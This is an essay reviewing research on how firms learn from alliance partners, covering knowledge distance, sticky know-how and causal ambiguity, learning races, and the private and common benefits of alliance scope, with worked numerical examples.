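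Özman and Llerena's result is also weaker evidence that similarity helps than it first appears, because they measured learning by the overlap after the alliance rather than the change in overlap. Firms that cited each other before an alliance would probably keep doing so even if they learned nothing from it. In their final estimates, a pair that began with one percentage point more overlap than another ended with only about a quarter of a point more, so on average it had gained less overlap. Some of this may be chance, because a few stray citations can make a pair look unusually close in one period and not in the next.

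The stronger evidence for similarity is still Lane and Lubatkin's study of drug and biotechnology firms, and it is consistent with an inverted U. If all the pairs in a sample are beyond the peak, the closer ones will learn more, and a researcher will conclude that similarity helps. In the formula with *b* = 1, learning falls from 0.24 to 0.09 as distance grows from 0.6 to 0.9. A sample entirely on the near side of the peak would show the opposite, since learning rises from 0.09 to 0.24 as distance grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

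The answer also depends on whether the knowledge is basic or specialised. Lane and Lubatkin's finding concerned basic knowledge, but most of the novelty in an alliance comes from specialised knowledge. A single distance score, whether based on patent classes or citations, combines the two.

Organisational differences also need separate treatment. Nooteboom and colleagues suggest that partners should be close in how they handle trust and risk, but further apart in what they know. This fits Lane and Lubatkin's result on pay and structure, since a firm seems unlikely to learn anything new from a partner's unfamiliar pay grades. Nooteboom and colleagues did not test the suggestion, because patents measure only technology. They mention that Wuyts, Colombo and colleagues separated technological from organisational differences in *Empirical Tests of Optimal Cognitive Distance*.

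Partners' knowledge also becomes less distant as they work together, so they understand each other better but have less that is new to tell each other. Nooteboom therefore expected innovation to rise and then fall with the length of an alliance, and according to Nooteboom and colleagues, Wuyts and colleagues confirmed this. Özman and Llerena also found an inverted U in duration, peaking at roughly two years. If firms expect to work together for a long time, a partner that is slightly too distant at the start may therefore be a better choice than one at the ideal distance.

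### How far to trust the curve

The evidence for an inverted U is reasonable, but the exact turning points deserve little confidence. Sampson, like Nooteboom and colleagues, relied mainly on a negative and statistically significant squared term. This term shows that the line bends, but it can also be significant when the line rises steeply and then levels off. To establish an inverted U, researchers need enough cases on both sides of the peak to show a clear rise before it and a clear fall after it.

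In the study of chemical, car and drug companies, most of the observations lie near the top of the curve. The average distance was 41.8, slightly past the peak, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Within one standard deviation of the average, the expected number of exploratory patents stays within about 13% of its maximum. Even at the greatest distance in the sample, 52.5, it is only about 21% below the maximum. The data are therefore stronger evidence that very close partners are a poor choice for exploration than that distant ones are.

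Sampson's sample has the opposite weakness. The median distance was 1.00, the maximum, so at least half of her observations involve partners with no measured overlap. Her curve peaks at 0.62, more than two standard deviations below the average distance, so its rising side depends on a small minority of cases. However, she got very similar results when she repeated the analysis without the observations at the maximum. The two studies are stronger evidence together than either is alone, although they cover different industries and use different scales.

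Some of the distance in these studies may come from how the researchers measured it. Sampson's measure treats closely related patent classes as no more alike than unrelated ones, so two firms that work on nearly the same problem can appear to have nothing in common if their patents are in different classes. Her method also gave the maximum distance to 64 alliances in which none of the firms had any recent patents, although leaving out such firms did not change her results much.

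Nooteboom and colleagues could not link patents to particular alliances, so they averaged the distances between a company and all its partners, a limitation they acknowledge. In the formula with *b* = 1, a firm with one partner at 0.1 and another at 0.9 has an average distance of 0.5, which looks ideal, but it learns only 0.09 from each, about a third of what it would learn from a partner at 0.5. Sampson measured distance for each alliance, but she too counted all of a firm's patents afterwards, including those unrelated to the partner. Both studies measure how innovative firms become, which only indirectly shows how much one firm learned from another.

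Firms also don't choose their partners at random. Özman and Llerena report that Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1998), in *Technological overlap and interfirm cooperation*, found alliances most likely between firms at an intermediate distance. Managers may already know roughly which distance works best. Very similar firms may also avoid each other because they compete for the same customers, and very different firms may never meet. Either way, alliances between very similar or very different firms are unusual, and whatever led those firms to ally may also affect how much they learn.

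Sampson's estimates changed greatly when she corrected for the fact that firms choose between a contract and a joint venture. She made no similar correction for the choice of partner, though she notes that firms often prefer partners they already know or have no better option. This could make distance look less harmful to learning than it is. A firm may choose a very distant partner because some of its scientists used to work in the partner's field, and they would understand the partner much better than the firm's patents suggest. A firm without such scientists that chose an equally distant partner would probably learn less than the curve predicts.

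## What makes know-how hard to pass between firms?

A firm can learn little even from a partner that is at a suitable distance, has much to teach and wants to teach it. Even units of the same company, which have few secrets to keep from each other, often fail to copy each other's best work. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reports that General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between divisions and that IBM had limited success in spreading its redesigned logistics. He also often found performance gaps of two to one between otherwise comparable units, and occasionally gaps of ten to one.

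Szulanski calls know-how "sticky" when it is difficult to transfer. Secrecy and laziness can make it sticky, but some of the difficulty comes from the know-how itself.

### Tacit skills

Polanyi's best-known example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, at an angle that depends on the bicycle's speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

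Suppose a student firm asks an experienced operator how she runs a coating machine. She lists the settings and the checks she makes, but leaves out the change in sound that makes her slow the machine down, because she no longer notices that she is listening for it. Although she hid nothing on purpose, the student firm's machine will still produce more scrap than hers.

Groups can also hold tacit knowledge. Szulanski follows Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander, among others, in treating a firm's practices as partly individual skill and partly a way of working together. The operator and the maintenance crew may have learned over the years when to interrupt each other. If the student firm hired the operator, it would gain her skill at judging the machine by sound but not the crew's habits.

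### Complexity and dependence on the original setting

Know-how can be hard to transfer even when a manual covers every part of it. The parts of a complex process often depend on each other, so a small mistake in one can spoil the result. Suppose a process has 20 linked steps and the student firm has a 95% chance of copying each one correctly. If a single mistake ruins the product, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 50 steps, it falls to about 8%. Some mistakes in real processes do little harm, but a student firm that has mastered nearly every step can still get poor results.

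Complexity also means that no one person can teach the whole process. The problems Szulanski asked about in his survey included outside experts who could answer questions about their own specialty but had no overall view of the practice.

Other know-how works only where it developed. A paint shop in a dry region may have perfected its drying times without considering humidity, and its instructions will fail in a damp region. Know-how can also depend on the people and suppliers around it, which is one reason Toyota's production system was hard for General Motors to learn at NUMMI.

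In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 transfers inside companies and found that transfers across borders were harder when the practice was adapted to its new setting. They had expected adaptation to make these transfers easier. One possible reason for the result is that a student who changes a practice before it works cannot tell whether a failure comes from the change or from a mistake in copying. But the difficulty may also lead to the adaptation, since people whose transfer is going badly are likely to start changing things.

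Some adaptation is probably unavoidable. *Enriching Absorptive Capacity through Social Interaction* (2010) concludes that a subsidiary's employees need to interact with each other to fit new knowledge to local conditions. This is compatible with close copying if the student firm gets the copy working before adapting it.

### Causal ambiguity

Sometimes the teacher firm does not know why its own methods work. Uncertainty about which actions or resources produce a firm's results is called causal ambiguity. Lippman and Rumelt argued in 1982 that it is the most likely reason a firm's capability is difficult to replicate. In Szulanski's summary of their argument, causal ambiguity is present when nobody can determine the precise reasons for success or failure, even afterward.

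Causal ambiguity differs from tacitness. Everyone in a workshop may agree that its products last because of one welder's technique, although the welder cannot describe it. The technique is tacit, but the cause is clear. In another workshop, managers may have written down every procedure without knowing which of them keeps defects low. Still, the two often occur together. Reed and DeFillippi argued in 1990 that tacitness, complexity and specificity (how closely skills and equipment suit one particular use or partner) all create causal ambiguity.

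Ambiguity about what causes a firm's success can lead it to teach a partner the wrong thing, even when it is willing to share. Suppose a plant's managers credit their low defect rate to a training course, when the real cause is a supplier that quietly removes bad parts before delivery. They send their best trainers to the partner, whose defect rate barely falls. The partner may then suspect them of holding something back.

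### Evidence from inside companies

Szulanski tried to measure how much these barriers matter. He collected 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures and methods of calculating costs, in eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party. He estimated how strongly nine possible barriers were associated with difficulty at each stage of the transfer and with delays, overspending and disappointment.

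| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Student unit lacks absorptive capacity | 0.54 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Laborious and distant relationship | 0.33 |
| Student unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organisation | 0.10 |
| No record of the practice's usefulness | 0.09 |
| Teacher unit seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Teacher unit lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Student unit is poor at retaining new practices | −0.25 |

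A larger weight means a stronger association with difficulty, holding the other barriers constant. The negative weight surprised Szulanski. The transferred practices had been in use for only four to eight months, and he suggests that units good at retaining practices were still keeping their old ones.

Managers usually blame failed transfers on jealousy or a lack of incentives, whereas Szulanski concluded that ignorance matters more than unwillingness. His sample favours that conclusion because he accepted only companies that had strong incentives to transfer good practices and were already trying to do so. If nearly everyone is willing, differences in willingness cannot explain much about whether transfers succeed. He also counted a distant relationship between two units as a knowledge barrier because it obstructs communication, but the units may be distant because one of them does not want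 to help.

Some of his questions overlap too. His measure of difficulty includes whether the teacher unit could easily explain its superior results, which is close to asking about causal ambiguity. But it also includes the teacher's reluctance to share, which should have raised the weight on the teacher's motivation, yet that weight was still tiny.

The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires because of missing answers. When Szulanski dropped the measure with the most missing answers, he could use 142, and the same three barriers ranked highest. He considers the order of the others unreliable. He also had trouble finding transfers that companies had abandoned, so the most serious barriers may be missing from the data.

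### Evidence from alliances

Alliance partners may have less in common than two divisions of the same firm, and more to hide from each other. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, describe the firm as a community whose members share relationships and ways of coding information, and they argue that new knowledge is hard to replicate without such a community. For instance, two firms may have to work out that they use different names for the same machine fault, whereas two divisions may already share the same names.

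In *Ambiguity and the process of knowledge transfer in strategic alliances*, Simonin (1999) studied how 147 multinationals learned technology from their partners. His model has seven influences: tacitness, complexity, specificity, prior experience, the partner's protectiveness, and the cultural and organisational distance between the firms. He examined whether these factors affect learning through ambiguity, rather than directly as earlier researchers had generally assumed. A complex technology, for example, would be hard to learn because the learning firm cannot see what produces the results. *Peranan Ambiguity dalam Proses Alih Pengetahuan melalui Aliansi Stratejik*, which applied his model to 95 respondents in Indonesia, reports findings that support his.

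If this is right, a teacher firm can help the student firm work out which parts of its technology matter, without simplifying the technology itself. Ho, Ghauri and Kafouros, in *Knowledge Acquisition in International Strategic Alliances*, also treat ambiguity as something firms can partly overcome.

Simonin (2004), in *An empirical investigation of the process of knowledge transfer*, added learning intent, meaning how much the student firm wants to acquire its partner's know-how. Intent, which helped learning, and ambiguity, which hindered it, were consistently the most significant influences. The effects of the student's learning capacity and the partner's protectiveness depended on circumstances, including the firm's size, its culture and whether the partners were competitors.

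Causal ambiguity therefore obstructs learning both within and between companies, but motivation seems to matter much more between them. This makes sense if firms enter alliances with very different levels of interest in learning, whereas Szulanski's companies had all made transfers a priority. But the two researchers asked different questions, and Simonin surveyed firms only once, so managers whose firms learned a lot may remember intending to learn even if they hadn't. Both of his studies of technology have a sample of 147 multinationals, so they probably use the same survey and should not count as independent confirmations. He studied ambiguity in a separate sample of 151 multinationals in *Transfer of marketing know-how in international strategic alliances*.

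*Inter- and Intra-organizational knowledge transfer* (Van Wijk, Jansen and Lyles, 2008) is the first meta-analysis of this subject. It combines the results of many studies statistically, so it should be less sensitive to one researcher's sample. It found that the relationships differ depending on whether knowledge moves within a firm or between firms, which direction it travels and how researchers measure it. Szulanski's weights are therefore a poor guide to the size of each barrier in an alliance, even if the barriers are the same.

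Later meta-analyses give more weight to relationships. *Factors of stickiness in transfers* (2012) combined 31 studies covering 10,432 transfers between units of multinationals. Receiving units made better use of new know-how when they already had more absorptive capacity and when the units had social ties, a shared vision and trust. These transfers also took place within companies, where such ties are easier to build. *Knowledge transfer as a dynamic capability* (2025) found no significant relationship between knowledge transfer and either cultural or geographical distance. This doesn't fit well with Simonin's model, in which cultural distance is a source of ambiguity, although an average across many settings could hide an effect in some of them.

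### How the same barrier protects and obstructs

Know-how that is hard to transfer is also hard to copy. A firm with a tacit manufacturing method may prevent rivals from copying it for years, but the firm will struggle to reproduce the method in a second factory of its own or to teach it to a partner whose help it needs. Codification, or putting know-how into documents, drawings or software, should make both copying and teaching easier.

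Whether codification benefits a firm depends on whether it speeds up the firm's own transfer of know-how more than it speeds up rivals' imitation. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to move a new process to a foreign factory, and rivals need 48 months to imitate it. Both the firm's factories then use the process for 24 months before any rival does. If codification shortens both times by 12 months, this lead is still 24 months. If it shortens only the transfer by 12 months, the lead grows to 36 months.

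Zander and Kogut's results look more like the second case. They examined how long firms took to transfer a manufacturing capability and how long competitors took to imitate the product. Transfer was faster when a capability was easier to codify and teach. The time to imitation depended instead on how common the manufacturing knowledge was among competitors, and on whether the firm kept recombining its capabilities to improve the product or the process. If a firm keeps improving, it may lose little when a rival eventually works out its older methods.

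Know-how can be harder to protect from an alliance partner than from an outside imitator. An imitator usually has to work from the finished product, while a partner may receive the manual and be able to ask its author questions. If the firm codifies a process so that the partner can do its share of the work, the partner can also use the manual elsewhere, but leaving the process tacit hurts the joint project. Because tacitness makes know-how harder to transfer whether or not the firm wants to share it, firms also protect their knowledge deliberately.

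The difficulty of transferring know-how may protect a firm least against the rivals that matter most. *Knowledge and Organization* points out that scholars call knowledge both "sticky" and "leaky" but usually discuss the two descriptions separately. One of its examples of stickiness is how hard it is to move knowledge from a firm's research laboratories to its engineers. A rival's researchers may share more basic knowledge with those laboratories than the firm's own engineers do, so by Lane and Lubatkin's reasoning they might learn from the laboratories faster than the engineers do.

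### Does tacit knowledge pass only between people who work side by side?

It is more useful to ask how much working alongside a partner's staff helps a firm acquire tacit knowledge, and whether anything else can replace some of that contact, than to ask whether contact is the only way. Managers often hear that it is, but this can be true by definition. If a firm finds a way to teach a skill through a manual, one can always say that the skill was never really tacit.

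Contact between firms clearly helps know-how to pass. The transfers Szulanski studied went worse when the two units had a distant relationship, and Lyles and Salk found that the joint ventures in Hungary that learned most made more use of staff sent from abroad. But the benefit may come partly from trust. *The Strength of Weak Ties You Can Trust* (2004), which covers knowledge exchanges between pairs of people in three companies, argues that close relationships lead to useful knowledge because they create trust. If so, two engineers who trust each other and speak once a month might exchange more knowledge than two who share an office but are wary of each other.

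Codification can replace some of the contact between teacher and student. The operator of the coating machine could record its sound when she slows it down, and an engineer could turn the recording into an alarm. Writing a manual also forces the teacher to ask why each step is there, which may reduce causal ambiguity before the student arrives. But a manual helps only a student with the background to follow it, and it goes out of date quickly in a firm that keeps improving its methods.

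Exchanging staff moves know-how that nobody has written down. Song, Almeida and Wu showed in 2003 that people who change employers carry knowledge with them, which leads to new patents. What visiting engineers can learn depends on which firm they come from. Those from the student firm can see the setting in which a method works at the teacher's factory, including things the teacher's staff take for granted, while those from the teacher firm can see what is missing at the student's factory. Neither group takes a whole team's habits along, so a firm that wants to transfer those habits may need to move several people who already work together.

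Repeated projects especially help reduce causal ambiguity because partners can compare them. If one plant follows ten unusual practices and has few defects, nobody can tell which practices are responsible. If the partners then set up three more plants, each with a different seven of the ten, and only one has high defect rates, they can first examine the practices that only that plant lacks. Partners can also anticipate problems they met the first time. However, each new project gives a partner another chance to learn what the owner of the know-how meant to keep to itself.

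## How does an alliance become a race to learn?

When firms work together for long enough, both get chances to learn, but one may use them much better than the other. Hamel argued in 1991 that partners can compete for each other's skills while they cooperate on a product, and that the firm that learns more gains bargaining power. Once both firms understand this, each has a reason to learn what it needs before the other does.

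### Western firms and their Japanese partners

At first, American firms formed alliances abroad mostly to get help with selling. They brought the product, and a local partner brought knowledge of the customers. By the 1980s, large firms were also forming alliances with foreign firms they competed with worldwide. *Entry mode dynamics 2*, a textbook chapter on international strategy, explains that firms increasingly struggled to pay for the research behind a new product alone, or to launch it quickly enough without a partner's resources.

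Many of these rivals were Japanese. In Arthur D. Little's *Collaborating With Potential Competitors*, C. K. Prahalad and Hamel described Western managers who had become wary of joint ventures. These managers had learned from bad experiences that an alliance, particularly with an Asian partner, could give a new competitor cheap access to technology and markets. Prahalad and Hamel still thought few firms could do without alliances altogether, and they advised Western firms to become as good as Asian firms at competing inside them.

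Hamel (1991) studied nine alliances to explain why some partners learn more than others. He attributed the difference to how much a firm wants to learn (intent), how open its partner is (transparency) and how well the firm can absorb what it sees (receptivity).

### Intent, transparency and receptivity

Hamel defined intent as a firm's "initial propensity to view collaboration as an opportunity to learn". *Learning in International Strategic Alliances* (Liu and Zhang, 2014) reports that he found most Western firms intended only to use a partner's strength in place of a skill they lacked, which he called substitution. Their Japanese partners seemed to want to internalise the skill, or acquire it themselves.

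For example, a Western television maker with an outdated factory might buy sets from a Japanese firm and put its own name on them. The Western firm gets good sets to sell but makes no plan to learn how to build them. The Japanese firm might enter the same deal to learn which features European buyers will pay for, and assign several people to find out.

A firm that wants to internalise a skill often hopes to use it in more than one product. If it learns to make small, precise motors for video recorders, it can also use them in cameras and printers. The skill is then worth more to the firm than it would seem from the alliance's profits alone, and its partner may underestimate how much the firm wants to learn.

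Intent is the easiest determinant for managers to choose. They can make learning an explicit aim of the alliance, tell staff what to look for and ask them about it when they return. Yet *Learning and Knowledge Acquisition through International Strategic Alliances* observes that few firms manage this process systematically. A firm's competitive position also affects its intent. A firm that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to learn, while a market leader may assume its partner has nothing to teach it.

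Transparency, which Hamel also called "knowability", belongs to the teacher firm, whereas intent and receptivity belong to the student firm. Transparency depends on both the organisation and the skill. A visitor can learn little from a factory if nobody there will answer questions, but even if everyone answers freely, tacit skills remain hard to see.

Managers therefore control only part of a firm's transparency. If its staff work in a language that few outsiders speak, a partner will struggle to follow their conversations, whatever the firm's policy on sharing. Managers can, however, decide who meets the partner's staff and what they may discuss. Liu and Zhang cite work by Norman (2004) that adds three more factors: attitudes towards outsiders, how protective individual employees are, and how fast one partner builds its skills compared with the other.

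The student firm's pace of improvement matters because the teacher firm is improving too. Suppose the teacher is 40 points ahead on some measure of skill and improves by 10 points a year. A student that improves by 15 points a year will catch up in eight years, but one that improves by 8 points a year will fall further behind, even if the teacher hides nothing.

Receptivity is close to what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity. A firm's receptivity is largely set before an alliance starts, because it comes from years of research, product development and other technical work. Managers can decide to build more, but the partner may learn what it wants before they succeed.

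They can more quickly change how knowledge is used after it arrives. Liu and Zhang argue that a firm should build what its staff learn into its own systems and procedures. An engineer may return from a partner's factory with a better way to test parts, but the firm's procedures still require the old test. The firm has to change the procedure and train other staff before it can benefit. This may be hardest for a successful firm, whose managers have good reasons to trust the old way.

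### How the three combine

A student firm with strong intent learns little from a partner that keeps its skills hidden. Liu and Zhang describe an example from a 1994 study of joint ventures, in which the Chinese partners wanted to learn advanced Western technology but failed because the American partners protected it. Conversely, a very open firm may pass on little because its partner has no interest in learning or cannot understand what it sees.

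*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* combines receptivity and transparency into five strategies that a firm can follow in an alliance.

| Strategy | Receptivity | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | High | High |
| Competition | High | Low |
| Compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Accommodation | Low | High |
| Avoidance | Low | Low |

Learning is most unequal when one firm competes and the other accommodates. The competing firm reveals little but absorbs what it sees of its partner, which reveals a lot and absorbs little. If both firms compete, each is ready to learn but its partner reveals little, so neither may learn much, and the alliance may produce less learning overall than if only one competed.

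Many of the alliances that worried Western managers were one-sided in this way. A Western firm that wanted only substitution was not in a learning race, at least until it noticed what its partner had learned.

### Supply deals and daily contact

Hamel, Prahalad and Doz (1989), in *Collaborate with your competitors*, warned managers that skills can flow mostly one way in supply deals where one firm makes a product that the other sells under its own brand. The finished products reveal to the buyer only some of how they were made, while the supplier receives specifications, complaints about quality and orders that show what customers want. The supplier also gains the manufacturing practice that the buyer loses.

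The buyer may then become more dependent with each new product. Because it has closed its own production line, it has fewer engineers who could design the next model, so it asks the supplier to do more of the work. Soon it may not be able to judge whether the supplier's price is fair. *Entry mode dynamics 2* reports that the 1989 article advised firms to keep developing their strengths independently and avoid a vicious cycle of dependence on the partner.

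Liu and Zhang found a similar pattern in their study of six technology firms in Taiwan, a newly industrialised economy. Local suppliers advanced from simple assembly to sophisticated product design as multinationals bought more of their innovation from outside. This fits the warning about supply deals, but the multinationals handed over much of the work deliberately because they could not do everything efficiently themselves. The suppliers' progress does not show that the buyers were worse off. Liu and Zhang also note that buyers can now learn from suppliers.

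A supply deal at least limits how often the two firms' staff meet. In a joint project, engineers may talk every day, and Hamel and colleagues saw these conversations as an important source of leaks. Senior managers negotiate what the firms will share, but engineers decide what to say when a colleague from the partner firm asks a question. For example, an agreement might cover the drawing of a plastic case. When a visitor asks why the case has a ridge along one side, the engineer explains that it stops the plastic from warping, and then describes two cheaper designs that failed. The agreement doesn't cover the failed designs, but knowing about them could save the partner months of work.

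Any single answer is unlikely to matter much, but if 20 engineers each answer two such questions a week for 48 weeks, the partner has 1,920 answers by the end of the year. Lawyers could not check them all, and engineers who refused to answer would be poor colleagues.

This helps explain Hamel's view that process may affect what partners learn more than structure does. Two firms could sign identical agreements and learn very different amounts because of who attends the meetings and what they ask. Doz and Hamel made a similar argument in a later book, where they blamed the failure of alliances on a lack of management over time rather than on their original design, according to IndustryWeek's *New Doz, Hamel Book Explains Alliance-Building Process* (2005).

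An alliance's structure still seems to matter, since Sampson found that joint ventures worked better than contracts when the partners' technologies were very different. But a joint venture could make both firms more innovative and also give the firm that is more eager to learn more opportunities to do so.

### From unequal learning to renegotiation or exit

Unequal learning changes an alliance because it changes what each partner could do alone. Suppose firms A and B earn 100 a year together, and each could earn 20 alone. Cooperation adds 60. If they split this gain equally, each receives 50 (20 plus 30).

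Now suppose B learns A's skills while A learns nothing.

| What B has learned | A could earn alone | B could earn alone | A receives in the alliance | B receives in the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Some of A's skills | 20 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| All that it needs | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

In the second row, cooperation adds only 30 to what the firms could earn separately. B can demand 65 because it would still earn 50 if the talks failed, whereas A would fall to 20. B might demand a larger share of profits, more seats on the board of a joint venture or control over the next product. In the third row, cooperation adds nothing, so B has no financial reason to stay.

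The figures may understate A's loss. If B left and competed for A's customers, A might earn only 10 alone, not 20. In the second row, A would then receive 30 and B 70. B's learning therefore hurts A by making B both less dependent on A and a more dangerous competitor.

If both firms learn equally, their shares stay the same but the alliance becomes less necessary. When each can earn 40 alone, cooperation adds only 20 to their combined earnings, and each firm still receives 50. Either would lose only 10 by leaving, so a small quarrel might be enough to end the alliance.

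A firm that foresees this has a reason to start learning early, even if it trusts its partner's present intentions and has no wish to leave. It may only want to avoid being the partner that has to accept 35. An alliance that began with one partner eager to learn can therefore become a race, although whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much the firms could gain outside the alliance and inside it.

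*Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997) develops the link between learning and bargaining power into a theory of why joint ventures end. Inkpen and Beamish call a venture unstable if the partners' relationship undergoes a major change that at least one of them considers unplanned and premature. A venture that closes on the agreed date is therefore stable. If the foreign partner instead buys out a surprised local partner after three years, the venture is unstable, even if the foreign partner had planned the purchase from the start.

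Inkpen and Beamish focus on foreign firms that enter a country with a local partner because they don't know its customers, suppliers or officials. Once the foreign firm has learned enough about them, it no longer depends on the local partner, and the original bargain becomes obsolete. The usual fear about technology is the reverse, that the local firm will learn from the foreign one.

The local partner may also be learning the foreign firm's technology. In that case, which firm gains power depends on how quickly each kind of knowledge loses its value. If the technology changes every two years, the local firm will keep needing new versions, while the foreign firm may need the local partner's introductions only once. But if the technology hardly changes and the market is unpredictable, the local firm may be the first to stop needing its partner.

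### Why a long alliance may not be a successful one

Hamel argued that longevity and stability may be poor measures of an alliance's success, although many people judge alliances by how long they last. A firm that joined an alliance to acquire a skill may leave as soon as it has the skill, and from its point of view the alliance has succeeded. Another firm may stay in a seemingly stable alliance for 20 years because it has lost the ability to make its own product and cannot do without its partner.

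How long partners keep learning is also a poor guide to how long they should stay together. Özman and Llerena found that learning declines in longer alliances, but two firms might still have good reasons to continue, such as sharing the cost of a factory.

Hamel's objection to judging alliances by how long they last creates a problem for his own theory, because almost any outcome seems to fit it. An alliance may end early because one partner learned a great deal, or last because one partner became dependent. A researcher therefore needs to find out who learned what before using the end of an alliance as evidence of a race.

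The bargaining theory also has to account for joint ventures that last. *Structural Stability and Reconfiguration of International Joint Ventures* (1998) argues that earlier research treated these ventures as inherently unstable and could not explain why many survive for a long time. It examines the forces that hold ventures together as well as those that pull them apart. Partners might stay together, for example, because they have built a factory that neither could use alone, or because renegotiating is cheaper than separating. In the table above, B gains bargaining power well before it has a reason to leave, so unequal learning might produce many renegotiated alliances for each one that ends.

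### How far nine alliances can support the theory

Hamel cites the founding text of grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what they observe instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. The method suited a subject that few people had studied closely, and it could reveal steps that a survey would miss. But the cases used to build a theory cannot also test it independently, and nine alliances cannot show how often learning races occur.

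The small number of cases also makes it hard to separate the effects of the three determinants. Even if each determinant can only be high or low for each firm, a pair of firms can have 64 different combinations. If the Japanese firms in a sample were mostly eager to learn and revealed little, while their Western partners were mostly open and uninterested in learning, either difference could explain why the Japanese firms learned more. A researcher would need alliances between two open firms with different levels of intent, or between two keen learners with different levels of openness, to tell which mattered.

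Intent is particularly hard to judge in retrospect. As in Simonin's surveys, success may affect what managers remember. Managers of a firm that learned little may also say they never wanted to learn, because this sounds better than admitting they tried and failed.

The articles by Hamel and his colleagues also give each other limited support. Hamel co-wrote both the 1989 article and the Arthur D. Little article, which drew on the same five-year study of 15 alliances. The nine alliances he studied probably came from the same research programme.

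Japan's rapid economic rise in these years drew much Western criticism, and a manager who had lost ground to a Japanese partner might have found it easier to blame the partner's cunning than his own firm's mistakes. The American firms that protected their technology in China are an exception to the contrast between open Western firms and closed Asian ones, but they fit Hamel's account of transparency well. His three determinants may therefore apply more widely than his description of Western and Japanese firms.

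The most serious doubt concerns the firms that seemed to lose. A Western firm might have stopped making televisions because its partner had learned its skills, or because it had already decided to leave the business and used the alliance to do so gradually. In both cases, the firm would buy more from its partner, close its factories and end up dependent. Low intent to learn doesn't show which explanation is right, because a firm that plans to leave a business has no reason to learn how to run it better.

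Such a firm may not have lost anything from the alliance. If it could no longer make televisions profitably, buying them from a partner might have given it several more years of sales and time to move its engineers to other work. Grant and Baden-Fuller argue that firms often ally to use each other's skills, not to acquire them, which would apply here. Mowery and colleagues' evidence of specialisation is consistent with their argument.

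A researcher could separate the two explanations by looking at what the firm was doing before the alliance. If it was still building factories and hiring engineers, it is more plausible that its partner out-learned it. If it had been cutting investment for years, withdrawal is the better explanation. The researcher could also compare the firm with similar firms that had no alliance. Suppose the firm's market share fell from 20% to 12% during the alliance, while the similar firms' shares fell from 20% to 13%. The alliance could then explain only about one of the eight percentage points lost, even if the partner had learned a great deal.

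## When does racing pay better than cooperating?

Whether a firm gains by racing depends largely on where it can use what it learns. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, divide the gains from an alliance into private and common benefits. A firm earns private benefits alone, when it takes skills learned from its partner and uses them in parts of its business unrelated to the alliance. Both partners earn common benefits when the alliance's own business uses what they have both learned, though one may earn more than the other. If a carmaker learns about batteries in a joint project on electric vans, its profits from the vans are a common benefit, and any extra profits from putting the batteries in its forklift trucks are a private benefit.

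Khanna and colleagues conclude that partners compete most severely when a firm's private benefits are high relative to its common benefits. This ratio depends on the firm's relative scope, the share of its markets that the alliance covers. A firm with low relative scope has many other markets where it might use its partner's skills.

### Who has more reason to race

Suppose an alliance covers two markets. Firm A is active in both and eight others, while firm B is active in both and two others. Each firm can earn a private benefit of 2 in each of its markets outside the alliance, and earns a common benefit of 10.

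| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative scope | 2/10 = 0.2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Private benefit | 8 × 2 = 16 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Common benefit | 10 | 10 |
| Private-to-common ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratio if the common benefit is 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A has more reason to race than B and should also spend more on learning. Suppose that sending extra engineers costs 3 and raises a firm's chance of learning its partner's skills before the alliance ends from 60% to 90%. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 4.8 to A (0.3 × 16) but only 1.2 to B (0.3 × 4), so only A should send the engineers.

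Once A has learned what it wanted, it can collect its private benefit whether or not it stays, so only the common benefit gives it a reason to continue. If finishing the joint project would cost A another 12, A will leave if the common benefit is 10 and stay if it is 20. *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* (Kapmeier, 2005) describes the extreme case, a firm that wants only private benefits and ends the alliance as soon as it has finished learning.

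B would make the same calculation after learning A's skills. The ratio therefore indicates which firm is in more of a hurry to learn, but whether a firm stays afterwards depends on whether the remaining common benefit exceeds the cost of earning it. A larger common benefit reduces the hurry and gives a firm more reason to stay.

Relative scope is only a rough guide to private benefits. If A's eight other markets include insurance and hotels, a new manufacturing skill may be worth nothing in those two. Relative scope can also change during an alliance. If B entered six more markets where it could use A's skills, its relative scope would fall to 0.2 and its ratio would rise to 1.6, the same as A's.

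A private benefit does not necessarily harm the partner either. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, point out that if a firm can use its new knowledge elsewhere without endangering the alliance, the alliance becomes more attractive to it. Their concern is with what they call rival benefits, which a firm can collect only by ending the collaboration. In the example, B has little to fear from A's use of its skills in markets where B does not compete. B should worry more that A will stop sharing or leave before the joint project is finished.

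### What the choice of scope changes

Partners influence both kinds of benefit when they decide which activities and markets the alliance will cover. Khanna (1998), in *The Scope of Alliances*, considers this one of the most important decisions alliance managers make, although academics have paid it little attention.

To extend the example, suppose each firm earns a common benefit of 5 for every market the alliance covers and still earns a private benefit of 2 for every market outside it. Both firms are active in all the markets the alliance covers.

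| Markets covered | A's relative scope | A's ratio | B's relative scope | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 18/5 = 3.6 | 0.25 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 16/10 = 1.6 | 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 12/20 = 0.6 | 1.0 | 0/20 = 0 |

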